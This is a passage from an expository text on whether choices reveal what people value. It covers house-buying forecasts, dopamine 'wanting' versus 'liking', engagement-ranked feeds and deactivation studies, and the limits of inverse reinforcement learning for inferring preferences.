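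The errors also varied with buyers' values. Odermatt and Stutzer used survey answers to separate buyers who gave relatively more weight to income, success and being able to buy things from those who gave more weight to family, friends and helping others. Just before moving, the first group overestimated their future satisfaction by 0.49 points, while the second group made no measurable error. This suggests that some buyers had mistaken beliefs about what would make them happy, and did not just lack information about owning a house.

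The study does not settle the important question for Ruth's friend, whether the buyers chose the wrong option, because nobody observed how satisfied these 839 people would have been if they had stayed where they were. A forecast can be too high without changing which option is better. Suppose two buyers both overestimate life in the new house by 0.25 points and correctly predict life if they went on renting. The first expects to gain 0.40 by buying and actually gains 0.15, so her choice is right. The second expects to gain 0.10 and actually loses 0.15. An observer who inferred from the purchase that buying made life better would be right about the first buyer and wrong about the second.

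The study also measured satisfaction with life, which is a judgement, so its results don't directly show whether people choose what gives them pleasure. A man can be satisfied with owning a house even if he spends his weekends unhappily clearing its gutters. The researchers also allow that a hopeful belief may be worth having for its own sake, since people enjoy looking forward to a home. A buyer who happily dreamed about the garden for three years has already had some of the pleasure, even if the garden disappoints her.

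### Measuring what a rat likes

Forecasts and memories are both beliefs about pleasure. Experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, suggest that how much an animal wants a reward can change without any change in how much the animal enjoys it.

Showing this in rats requires a way to measure enjoyment that doesn't rely on their choices. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use facial expressions. Babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. These expressions change with the animal's needs. Very salty water makes a rat gape, but if the rat is short of salt, the same water makes it lick its lips. People short of salt also report that salt tastes good.

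The researchers deliver the liquid straight into the rat's mouth. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that if a rat has to walk to a bottle, the amount it drinks depends on its motivation as well as on the taste. A rat that drinks little may dislike the liquid or may not be motivated to get it.

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues agreed and assumed that wanting and liking always went together, so they expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. But Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that drugs that block dopamine did not change the rats' facial expressions. The researchers then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine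 in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when sugar water reached their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, which makes it less likely that the expression was a fixed response to sugar.

Raising dopamine activity made rats put more effort into getting food, but they showed no more enjoyment when they ate it. Robinson and Berridge use these findings to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems more and more responsive to things they associate with it, such as a familiar street corner. Their urge to take the drug grows, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

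### Doubts about the measure

Some evidence suggests that dopamine does affect liking. Rats lick in bursts, and researchers often treat longer bursts as a sign that a rat likes its drink more. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that blocking one type of dopamine receptor shortens the bursts, much as diluting the sugar solution does. Berridge's side can answer that a rat still has to work for its drink by licking, so a shorter burst may mean only that it is less motivated. This answer is plausible, but it will mainly convince people who already think that motivation and liking are separate.

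Facial expressions are imperfect evidence too, because they may occur when an animal feels little or nothing. Rats whose forebrains have been disconnected still lick their lips at sweet tastes, according to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, and so do infants born without most of the brain. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* therefore separates a basic "liking" reaction, which may be unconscious, from the conscious enjoyment that a person can report. The rats in Berridge's experiments had intact forebrains, and their expressions changed with hunger and learning, so the expressions probably do track something important, though only humans can tell us whether it is pleasure.

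The human evidence is fairly good. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008) say in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* that the brain circuits for reward are largely the same in people and other animals. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such things. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce people's desire for cocaine and amphetamine but not the pleasure of taking them.

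Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so small that the users felt nothing and their hearts showed no effect. They said both buttons were worthless. Yet they pressed the one for cocaine more often, and they often insisted they had tried the two equally. An observer who inferred pleasure from their choices would have concluded that they felt a pleasure they did not report.

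These are unusual people in unusual states, and ordinary wants are harder to study. *Assessing food appeal and desire to eat* mentions researchers who avoided asking people directly how much they wanted and liked a food, because people may not be able to tell wanting from liking. A brain-imaging study, *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, gives some reason to think they can. Activity in different parts of the prefrontal cortex followed people's ratings of wanting and of liking, so people must have been drawing some distinction between the two.

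Researchers also disagree about how dopamine affects choice. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changing an animal's dopamine changes how hard it will work for a better food, but not which food it prefers when both are freely available. If this is right, a choice between two foods within easy reach is better evidence of liking than a choice between a nearby food and a better one behind a barrier.

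### Do these experiments show that we desire more than pleasure?

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), the writer Luke Muehlhauser argues that we want some things besides pleasure. When people tell him that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants, or that a superintelligent machine should simply maximise it, he first asks whether they would enter a version of Nozick's machine that gives them the greatest possible pleasure and carries them into deep space, where nobody could disturb them. Most say no. Because such intuitions can mislead, he then turns to the brain, where raising dopamine makes animals and people want a reward more without enjoying it more.

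People may want things other than pleasure, but this does not follow from the fact that wanting and liking depend on separate brain systems. A charity's fundraising office can be separate from its clinic, and can bring in more money in a year when the clinic treats the same number of patients, yet still raise money only for the clinic. Wanting and liking could likewise have different causes in the brain even if pleasure were all a person wanted.

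Muehlhauser gives a better example, in rats that had never been short of salt and had only known salty water as unpleasant. When they first ran short of salt, their brains showed the activity that goes with wanting as soon as they tasted salty water. They could not have been pursuing a pleasure they remembered. But rats that are short of salt also like it, so they wanted something that was now pleasant, which a hedonist can accept.

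The cocaine users are harder for a hedonist to explain, since they pressed for a drug from which they reported no pleasure. Their choices count against Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine everything we do. Whether they also count against the claim that people ultimately *desire* only pleasure depends on what a desire is. Berridge and Robinson use "wanting" in quotation marks to mean an urge that a cue sets off, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains. They distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which has a goal the person can state. The cocaine users had such an urge, but none of them would have said that he wanted that button.

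When Muehlhauser says that people also want to visit Costa Rica and help those they love to succeed, he means wanting in the usual sense. The dopamine experiments do not bear on these wants. A commenter on his post made much the same complaint, but suggested that people might also want a dose of dopamine, so that a proper machine would stimulate wanting along with liking. That suggestion goes too far. A mother who refuses the machine because she wants to see her children grow up is not objecting to a lack of urges. What her refusal shows about her desires does not depend on the discovery of dopamine.

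### Popcorn, golf and slot machines

A few weeks later, in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked why a mind would have both wanting and liking. His answer draws on reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reward came. He suggests that liking is how a reward feels and wanting is how the resulting motivation feels. He warns that researchers in the field do not take this view.

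The two usually go together, but Alexander gives several reasons why they may not. Rewards teach people to act in a particular setting, so someone who has enjoyed popcorn at the cinema may crave it there but never at a used-car dealer's, though it would taste the same. Occasional rewards can also keep people at something they mostly dislike. A beginning golfer curses himself at nearly every hole, then plays one hole well and comes back the next week. People also put too much weight on the next few seconds. Alexander describes browsing the internet for half an hour because the novel he is enjoying is in the next room.

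Alexander concludes that it is not very useful to talk of "preferences" in such cases. One could ask whether he prefers browsing to the novel, or whether a man who hates every second at a slot machine is an addict or likes jackpots enough to put up with the rest. Alexander thinks any answer would oversimplify a shifting mixture of motives.

Not all of his examples support this. As one commenter said, it isn't odd for a preference for popcorn to depend on where one is, and Hausman's preference between coffee and beer varies in the same way. The novel example does support it, because Alexander would rather be reading the novel, and would say so, but the ten seconds of effort stop him. He fails to follow his own judgement, and we can describe him that way only if we keep the idea of a preference that his behaviour does not show.

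Alexander's theory is also incomplete, because an animal's current bodily state can change what it wants before it has learned anything. If wanting came only from past rewards, the rats would have had to enjoy salt before they could want it. Learning still explains why the golfer comes back, and it probably explains much ordinary behaviour.

### Value or malfunction

Kahneman and colleagues point out that natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, not those that enjoy themselves most. A brain can therefore be working properly when it makes an animal pursue something it does not enjoy, as when a rat seeks salt before it has learned to like it. Whether wanting without liking is a malfunction depends on the standard, and for someone trying to learn what a person values, the natural standard is that person's own judgement.

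By that standard, many addicts suffer from a malfunction. Robinson and Berridge describe people who feel intense urges to take a drug although they sincerely want to stop and no longer expect to like it much. Karim also pursues something he enjoys less than the alternative, but he stands by his choice, so his wanting reflects something he values. The students who clicked on one unpleasant sound after another were probably more like the addicts, if their curiosity was a craving.

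Suppose Karim and Tom both work on puzzles until two in the morning every night, and neither enjoys it as much as he would enjoy a film. Karim does it because he wants the answers, while Tom wishes he could stop but starts again whenever he sees an unfinished puzzle. An observer who recorded every puzzle they opened for a year could see how strongly each man was drawn to puzzles, but not whether he approved of being drawn to them.

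The observer might offer them a pill that would remove the urge. Tom would presumably take it and Karim would refuse. But the timing matters, since a smoker who wants to quit may turn down such a pill when he has just lit a cigarette. If Tom refuses at midnight with a puzzle in front of him and accepts at breakfast, the observer has to decide which answer to believe. Most of us would believe the breakfast answer, because Tom was calm and had time to think. That judgement depends on a view about when people's answers reflect what they really want, which the observer did not get from watching Tom.

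## Social-media feeds that rank posts by what users click

Social-media companies are in much the same position with their users as the observer was with Tom. They have detailed records of what people click, which they use to decide what to show next.

### From clicks to the next post

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), in April 2023 Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it, watching its video, and staying on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

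A simple feed of this kind could work as follows.

1. The company records how users reacted to earlier posts.
2. A program learns from these records to estimate the chance that a particular user will react to a new post in each way.
3. The program multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds the results to give the post a score.
4. The user sees the highest-scoring posts first, and her reactions become new records.

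Suppose a feed gives a reply a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1. Ruth has a 2 per cent chance of replying to a friend's proof and a 40 per cent chance of liking it, so the proof scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. She has a 12 per cent chance of replying to an insulting post about her town and a 5 per cent chance of liking it, so that post scores 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.25 and appears first. She would reply because the post makes her furious, but a furious reply has the same weight as a grateful one.

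These predictions can be accurate without showing anything about what Ruth values. The company makes an assumption about her values when it takes a high score as a sign that she wants to see the post. Milli and colleagues describe this as optimising for revealed preferences. But Ruth's responses are weaker evidence than the choices Samuelson had in mind, which people make from a known set of options. Ruth replies to the insult without knowing that the proof is further down.

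### What Twitter users said they wanted

A feed may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people, rather than because of the ranking. Milli and colleagues therefore compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the latest tweets from the accounts a user follows.

Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

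The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers about chronological tweets varied.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

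People said they liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Someone judging by time spent would conclude that people preferred the ranked feed, which is not what they reported for political tweets.

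The effect on pleasure is harder to judge. The ranked tweets made readers happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since a company that tests how well its feeds keep users would presumably favour pleasant ones. Perhaps some readers had a better time with the ranked feed, as people can with a frightening film.

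Wanting to see a tweet is different from enjoying it. People might want to see reports of a war even though the reports sadden them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets expressed less anger and were less partisan than the ones Twitter had ranked highest, and they left readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious.

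The new feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the engagement feed. Ranking tweets by people's stated wishes therefore did not produce a feed that was fair to their opponents. The researchers point out that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. They add that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if more were available.

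The audit also covered only a single point in time, and its participants, recruited through an online site for paid tasks, were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed reflected the ranking as well as people's own choices, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. If the ranking had already led them to follow angrier accounts, comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's effect.

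### Paying people to leave

Rating single posts does not show whether a whole platform makes its users happier. Economists have studied that effect by paying people to deactivate their accounts.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They reported greater well-being but knew less about the news. Afterwards they put a lower money value on Facebook than they otherwise would have, and they kept using it less.

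*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment, which Meta employees and independent academics ran before the 2020 presidential election. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had said they would deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups took part in a deactivation so that they would not differ merely because one had been in a study about quitting.

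Participants reported how often they felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the change was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large.

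People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day on their phones, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all the saved time to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, so the benefit of spending the time offline could be larger or smaller than the one it measured.

The people who left for only a week went straight back. About 90 per cent of them used the platform on a typical day, the same as before the experiment. If they enjoyed the week off, that did not change their behaviour, whereas people in the earlier study who left Facebook for four weeks used it less afterwards. Perhaps a week is too short to notice a small improvement in mood or to break a habit.

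These results are evidence against treating heavy use as a sign of great pleasure, but the average effects are small, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people invited completed the study. People who would not leave for $25 a week may benefit more from the platforms than the participants did. Each participant also left while most of their friends stayed, and the researchers note that the effect could differ if many people left together.

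### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked how much each student would need if all the other participating students at the same university had been asked to deactivate in return for money. Lastly, they asked whether each student would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants' accounts deactivated, including their own.

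Students had a reason to answer truthfully. A student who said she needed $50 to leave knew that the researchers might later draw a random amount and pay her that much to leave, but only if it was at least $50. If she asked for more than she needed, she could miss an offer she wanted, and if she asked for less, she could end up with one she didn't want. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

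| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that students who did not use the platforms wanted them deactivated even more than users did. Of these non-users, 83 per cent would pay to have TikTok deactivated on their campus, and 56 per cent would pay to have Instagram deactivated.

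Suppose Ruth is an average TikTok user from this study. If we value her situation when nobody uses TikTok at $0, her situation when everybody uses it, including her, is worth −$24. If only she quit, she would be another $55 worse off, at −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, but she would prefer that nobody used it. These amounts are approximate because a mass deactivation would not have removed students outside the study.

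Even if Ruth cared only about her own pleasure, predicted it perfectly and always acted on her judgement, she could still use an app that makes her life less pleasant than it would be if the app did not exist. Her friend would be right to infer that using TikTok is better for her than not using it while her classmates do. He would be wrong only if he thought she was choosing between using TikTok and being on a campus without it, because she does not have that second option. Similarly, a man at a concert may stand because the row in front is standing and blocking his view, even though he would prefer everyone to sit.

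Economists usually measure what a product is worth to its users by how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Bursztyn and colleagues show when this measure is wrong. If *u*(on) is the value of using the platform while others use it, and *u*(off) is the value of not using it while others do, the usual measure is *u*(on) − *u*(off). The value of the platform's existence is *u*(on) alone, because the value when nobody uses it is set to 0. The two are equal only if *u*(off) is also 0, meaning that people who stay off are unaffected by others using it. For Ruth, *u*(on) is −$24 and *u*(off) is −$79, so the usual measure gives a benefit of $55 even though the platform's existence leaves her $24 worse off.

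When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40 per cent of the TikTok users and 76 per cent of the Instagram users. Fewer mentioned addiction. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, describes research from UNSW Business School with a similar conclusion, that platforms can keep people without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying.

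Users may dislike other people's use of TikTok for reasons besides missing out. They would still need to be paid $39 to leave after the others had been asked to leave. If the others all left, a user who stayed would be $39 better off than if nobody used TikTok, yet she is $24 worse off when everybody uses it than when nobody does. That would mean other people's use makes TikTok itself worse for her. Bursztyn and colleagues connect this with evidence that people enjoy having things that others don't. But participants may have assumed that many classmates would turn down the money, so the $39 may still include some fear of missing out.

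A student could also pay to shut down TikTok because she dislikes technology companies or seeing people stare at their phones. To test this, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. People valued the existence of map apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them, so the method does not make every app look bad. But few people think map apps are bad for their classmates, so the comparison does not rule out that some students would pay to rid their campus of TikTok for their younger friends' sake, even if they enjoyed using it themselves.

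The exact amounts may not apply to other users, because about half of the people who began the surveys chose not to take part in the deactivation study, and students are more likely than most people to have all their friends on the same app. Participants put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less, which suggests that people did not give low valuations just because they doubted it would happen.

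### Whether to believe the wishes or the behaviour

Some people must give survey answers that make them look better than they are. A man may tell a researcher that he wants fewer insults in his feed because a decent person would say that, and then click on the insults. A platform's defenders can argue that his clicks are better evidence of what he wants, because they take up his time. But the tweets that participants in the Twitter audit said they wanted were about as hostile to the other political side as the ones Twitter had chosen. Participants who were trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those tweets.

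The students' answers do not fit this explanation very well either. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would pay to have the app deactivated on their campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. If they had been trying to sound high-minded, we would expect more of them to say they wanted the app gone than to pay for its removal. The Instagram figures, 46 and 57 per cent, do fit the explanation. The two questions differ slightly, since someone might like a month without TikTok but not want to lose it for good.

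Defenders can argue more convincingly that people can gain a good deal from Facebook that questions about mood would miss. Participants in the 2025 experiment reported how often they felt happy, depressed or anxious. Their answers wouldn't reflect benefits such as learning that a cousin has had a baby or finding someone to repair a boiler. Being informed is another such benefit, and people who left Facebook in the 2020 study knew less about the news. A user who wants to be well informed could reasonably ask for $50 to leave, even if leaving would make her slightly happier.

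On this account, the high valuations are evidence of what people prefer, but they don't measure pleasure. Karim had the same kind of reasons for choosing mathematics over a film. The valuations probably still contain some mistakes, since people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. They may have learned that they had overestimated how much they would miss it. Or they may have found substitutes by then, such as reading a newspaper, in which case both valuations were correct at the time.

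### One more post

Ruth's trouble with TikTok comes from other people, whereas *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes trouble within the user. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

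Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if it likes the post, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account that the impulsive self may keep her there too long. The model has four quantities:

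- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead, for each post she looks at.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post makes the impulsive self want another. The researchers call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps her scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each of these costs her *W* because she gets nothing from them. If she opens the app, therefore,

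average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

She does not open it if the net value would be negative. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
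| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average visit from five posts to nine, but one makes the user much better off and the other makes her worse off. A company that looked only at the length of visits could not tell which was which. If it kept making the feed more moreish as long as visits got longer, it would stop just before she quit, when she would be getting almost nothing from it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the heaviest users are often the ones who announce they are deleting their accounts.

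Moreish posts are not always bad for the user, because a post that is hard to scroll past may also be worth more. Suppose *v* = 3 + 0.8*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases the net value of a visit from 10 to 11, but raising *p* to 0.9 reduces the net value to 4.6.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading users' behaviour. A real company also earns money from long visits, which gives it less reason to find out whether it has misread that behaviour.

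The model assumes that the reflective self is right. That is reasonable for someone like Tom, who wants to stop, but a user's reflective self could also be too strict and disapprove of any time she spends on jokes. The model also assumes that she knows how good a visit will be on average. If she does, opening the app shows that a visit is worth something to her, though the time she spends there does not show how much. The errors house buyers make suggest that people are not always so well informed.

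Even accurate forecasts would not show that she is glad the app exists, because the value of doing something else depends on where her friends are. With the very moreish feed, a visit gives her 5 × 3 = 15 over the time it takes to see 14 posts. With all her friends online, spending that time elsewhere would give her 14, so she opens the app. But if nobody had the app, her friends would be in the park. Suppose *W* would then be 1.5. The same time would give her 14 × 1.5 = 21, so she would be better off if nobody had the app.

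### Ranking by what people say they value

If clicks are poor evidence of what people want to see, a company could ask them. But Milli and colleagues explain that platforms seldom have such answers, because few users fill in surveys or press a button such as "Do not recommend". Clicks are recorded for everyone who opens the app. A real feed that ranked posts by people's answers would therefore have to predict those answers for most users, who had never been asked.

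In earlier work, Milli and her colleagues developed a method that combines surveys with passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post. It uses the behaviour only as far as it helps to predict what people say they want. Suppose people who linger on recipes usually say they want more of them, while people who linger on pictures of car crashes usually say they do not. The method would then count lingering in favour of recipes but not of crashes. Its accuracy depends on the surveys, and people who answer surveys may want different things from people who don't.

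The designers also have to decide how to order posts that users rate equally. In the Twitter audit, people could give each tweet only one of three answers, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues first broke the ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile tweets first, the feed contained far less hostility towards the other side, and it did not show people more tweets from their own side. This order still matched the users' answers, but the preference for civility came from the researchers.

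Agarwal and colleagues proposed using how soon people return as evidence instead. Someone who scrolls for an hour on impulse may regret it and stay away the next day, whereas someone who found the hour worthwhile is likely to come back. This makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But Ruth opens TikTok every morning to avoid missing what her classmates will be talking about. She may also say she wants to see more posts like the ones they share. Neither her visits nor her answers about posts would show that she would pay $24 to have the app deactivated for all of them.

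## Programs that infer values by watching people choose

A program that fills Ruth's feed only has to predict what she will click. Developers build other programs to work out what she values, so that these programs can help her in situations where nobody has seen her choose. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which formally specifies how much an agent values each outcome. The program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is hard to write. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches people scramble eggs and looks for a reward function that would explain what they do.

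In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

In this theory, a policy is what an agent would do in each situation. A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the agent's values, expressed as a reward function, into a policy. Ruth's friend has seen only part of her policy. To infer her reward function from it, he has to know her planner or assume one.

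### Different values behind the same rational behaviour

Even if Ruth is perfectly rational, her behaviour fits many reward functions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that one of them gives zero to everything, since someone who valued nothing would have no reason to act differently. Rawat and Rust mention another, in which the reward for each choice is the logarithm of how often a person makes it. This function fits any behaviour perfectly, but it contains no information beyond the record of her choices.

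Other wrong answers are harder to spot. Suppose drivers only want to get home quickly, so each minute of driving lowers their reward by 1 unit. A program watching them could infer that they also gain 5 units when they turn onto the road to the bridge and lose 5 when they leave the bridge. The gain and the loss cancel on every journey, so the true and inferred reward functions lead to the same routes. They predict different behavior if the council closes the bridge and diverts traffic just before it. Drivers who gained 5 units by turning would then turn onto that road more often, because they would no longer lose the 5 units afterwards.

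In general, if r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, we can choose any number h(s) for each situation and replace the reward with

r(s, a) + β × (the expected h of the next situation) − h(s),

where β is how much the agent cares about the next period relative to this one. In the driving example, β is 1, and h is 5 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone cannot narrow the reward function down any further than this, however much of it a program observes.

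When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, economists often choose one by fixing the reward of one action in each situation in advance, for instance by setting the reward of staying at home to zero. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because if the guess is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly. Researchers can instead watch the same people in another environment, such as the same town after a bridge has closed. A 2021 proof shows that behaviour in two environments determines the reward function up to a constant if the environments work differently enough. Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour.

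*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers players who respond to each other's strategies. Watching one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to determine a player's exact reward function, so the paper aims only for a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses. That may be enough to predict the player's next move, but it does not establish what the player's actual reward function is.

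### When the observer does not know how rational she is

These results assume that people act more or less rationally on their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program can infer if it must also work out the planner, the process that turns a person's values into choices. They assumed that the program already has an accurate model of the environment and a complete description of the person's policy (what she would do in any situation), so watching her longer would add nothing.

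Suppose Ruth always chooses research over a film. At least three pairs of planner and reward function produce this behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for research | Reward for a film | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pursues what she values | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| She pursues the opposite of what she values | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| She acts from habit and values neither | 0 | 0 | Take research, whatever the rewards |

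The general proof is that, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. How Ruth spends her evenings is therefore compatible with her valuing research, films or anything else. Watching her in a second town would not help the way it did with the drivers, because each of the three explanations can account for whatever she does there.

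A program meant to help Ruth has to identify the right explanation. Suppose research is worth 1 to her and films −1, or the other way round. If the program arranges the wrong evening, she loses 2 units. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 unit on average in either case, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind. Whatever a program does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

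### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

Most people would find the second and third explanations far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, does not favour the first explanation. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest description of Ruth's whole policy, including what she would do at work or in a fire, takes 1,000,000 bits, and an instruction such as "apply this planner to this reward function" takes 100 bits.

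1. Adding that instruction to any pair that fits her behaviour gives a description of her policy. No such pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, or her policy would have a description shorter than its shortest one.
2. The habit pair consists of her policy, an instruction to follow it whatever the rewards, and a reward of zero for everything. It takes about 1,000,100 bits, so it is within about 200 bits of the simplest pair possible.
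3. Whatever the true pair is, we can make an opposite pair by reversing all the rewards and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse them back. This takes only a few more bits, so the two are about equally simple.

Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish a woman who loves research from one who hates it and always does the opposite of what she wants. It may even favour the habit pair over the true pair.

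The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions for operations such as reversing a reward function are short. This leaves a gap in the proof, because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language. Someone could design a language that writes the true pair as a single 0 and makes everything else extremely long, but they would already have to know which pair was true.

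Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the habit pair. One of their reasons is that the true planner would have to describe a person's biases very precisely. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The two also point out that people disagree about what is irrational, so a complete record of behaviour would not settle which behaviour is irrational. These are good reasons but they do not prove the conjecture, although Gorman and Armstrong (2022) later treat it as established in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. The argument about the opposite pair does not depend on the conjecture.

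The program also has data only on behaviour, not on the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house at poker and will lose only if Bob has four tens. She calls. She may want to win his money, having judged from the cards that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to charm him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was assessing the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew what each variable stood for. We are much further from being able to read a human brain this way.

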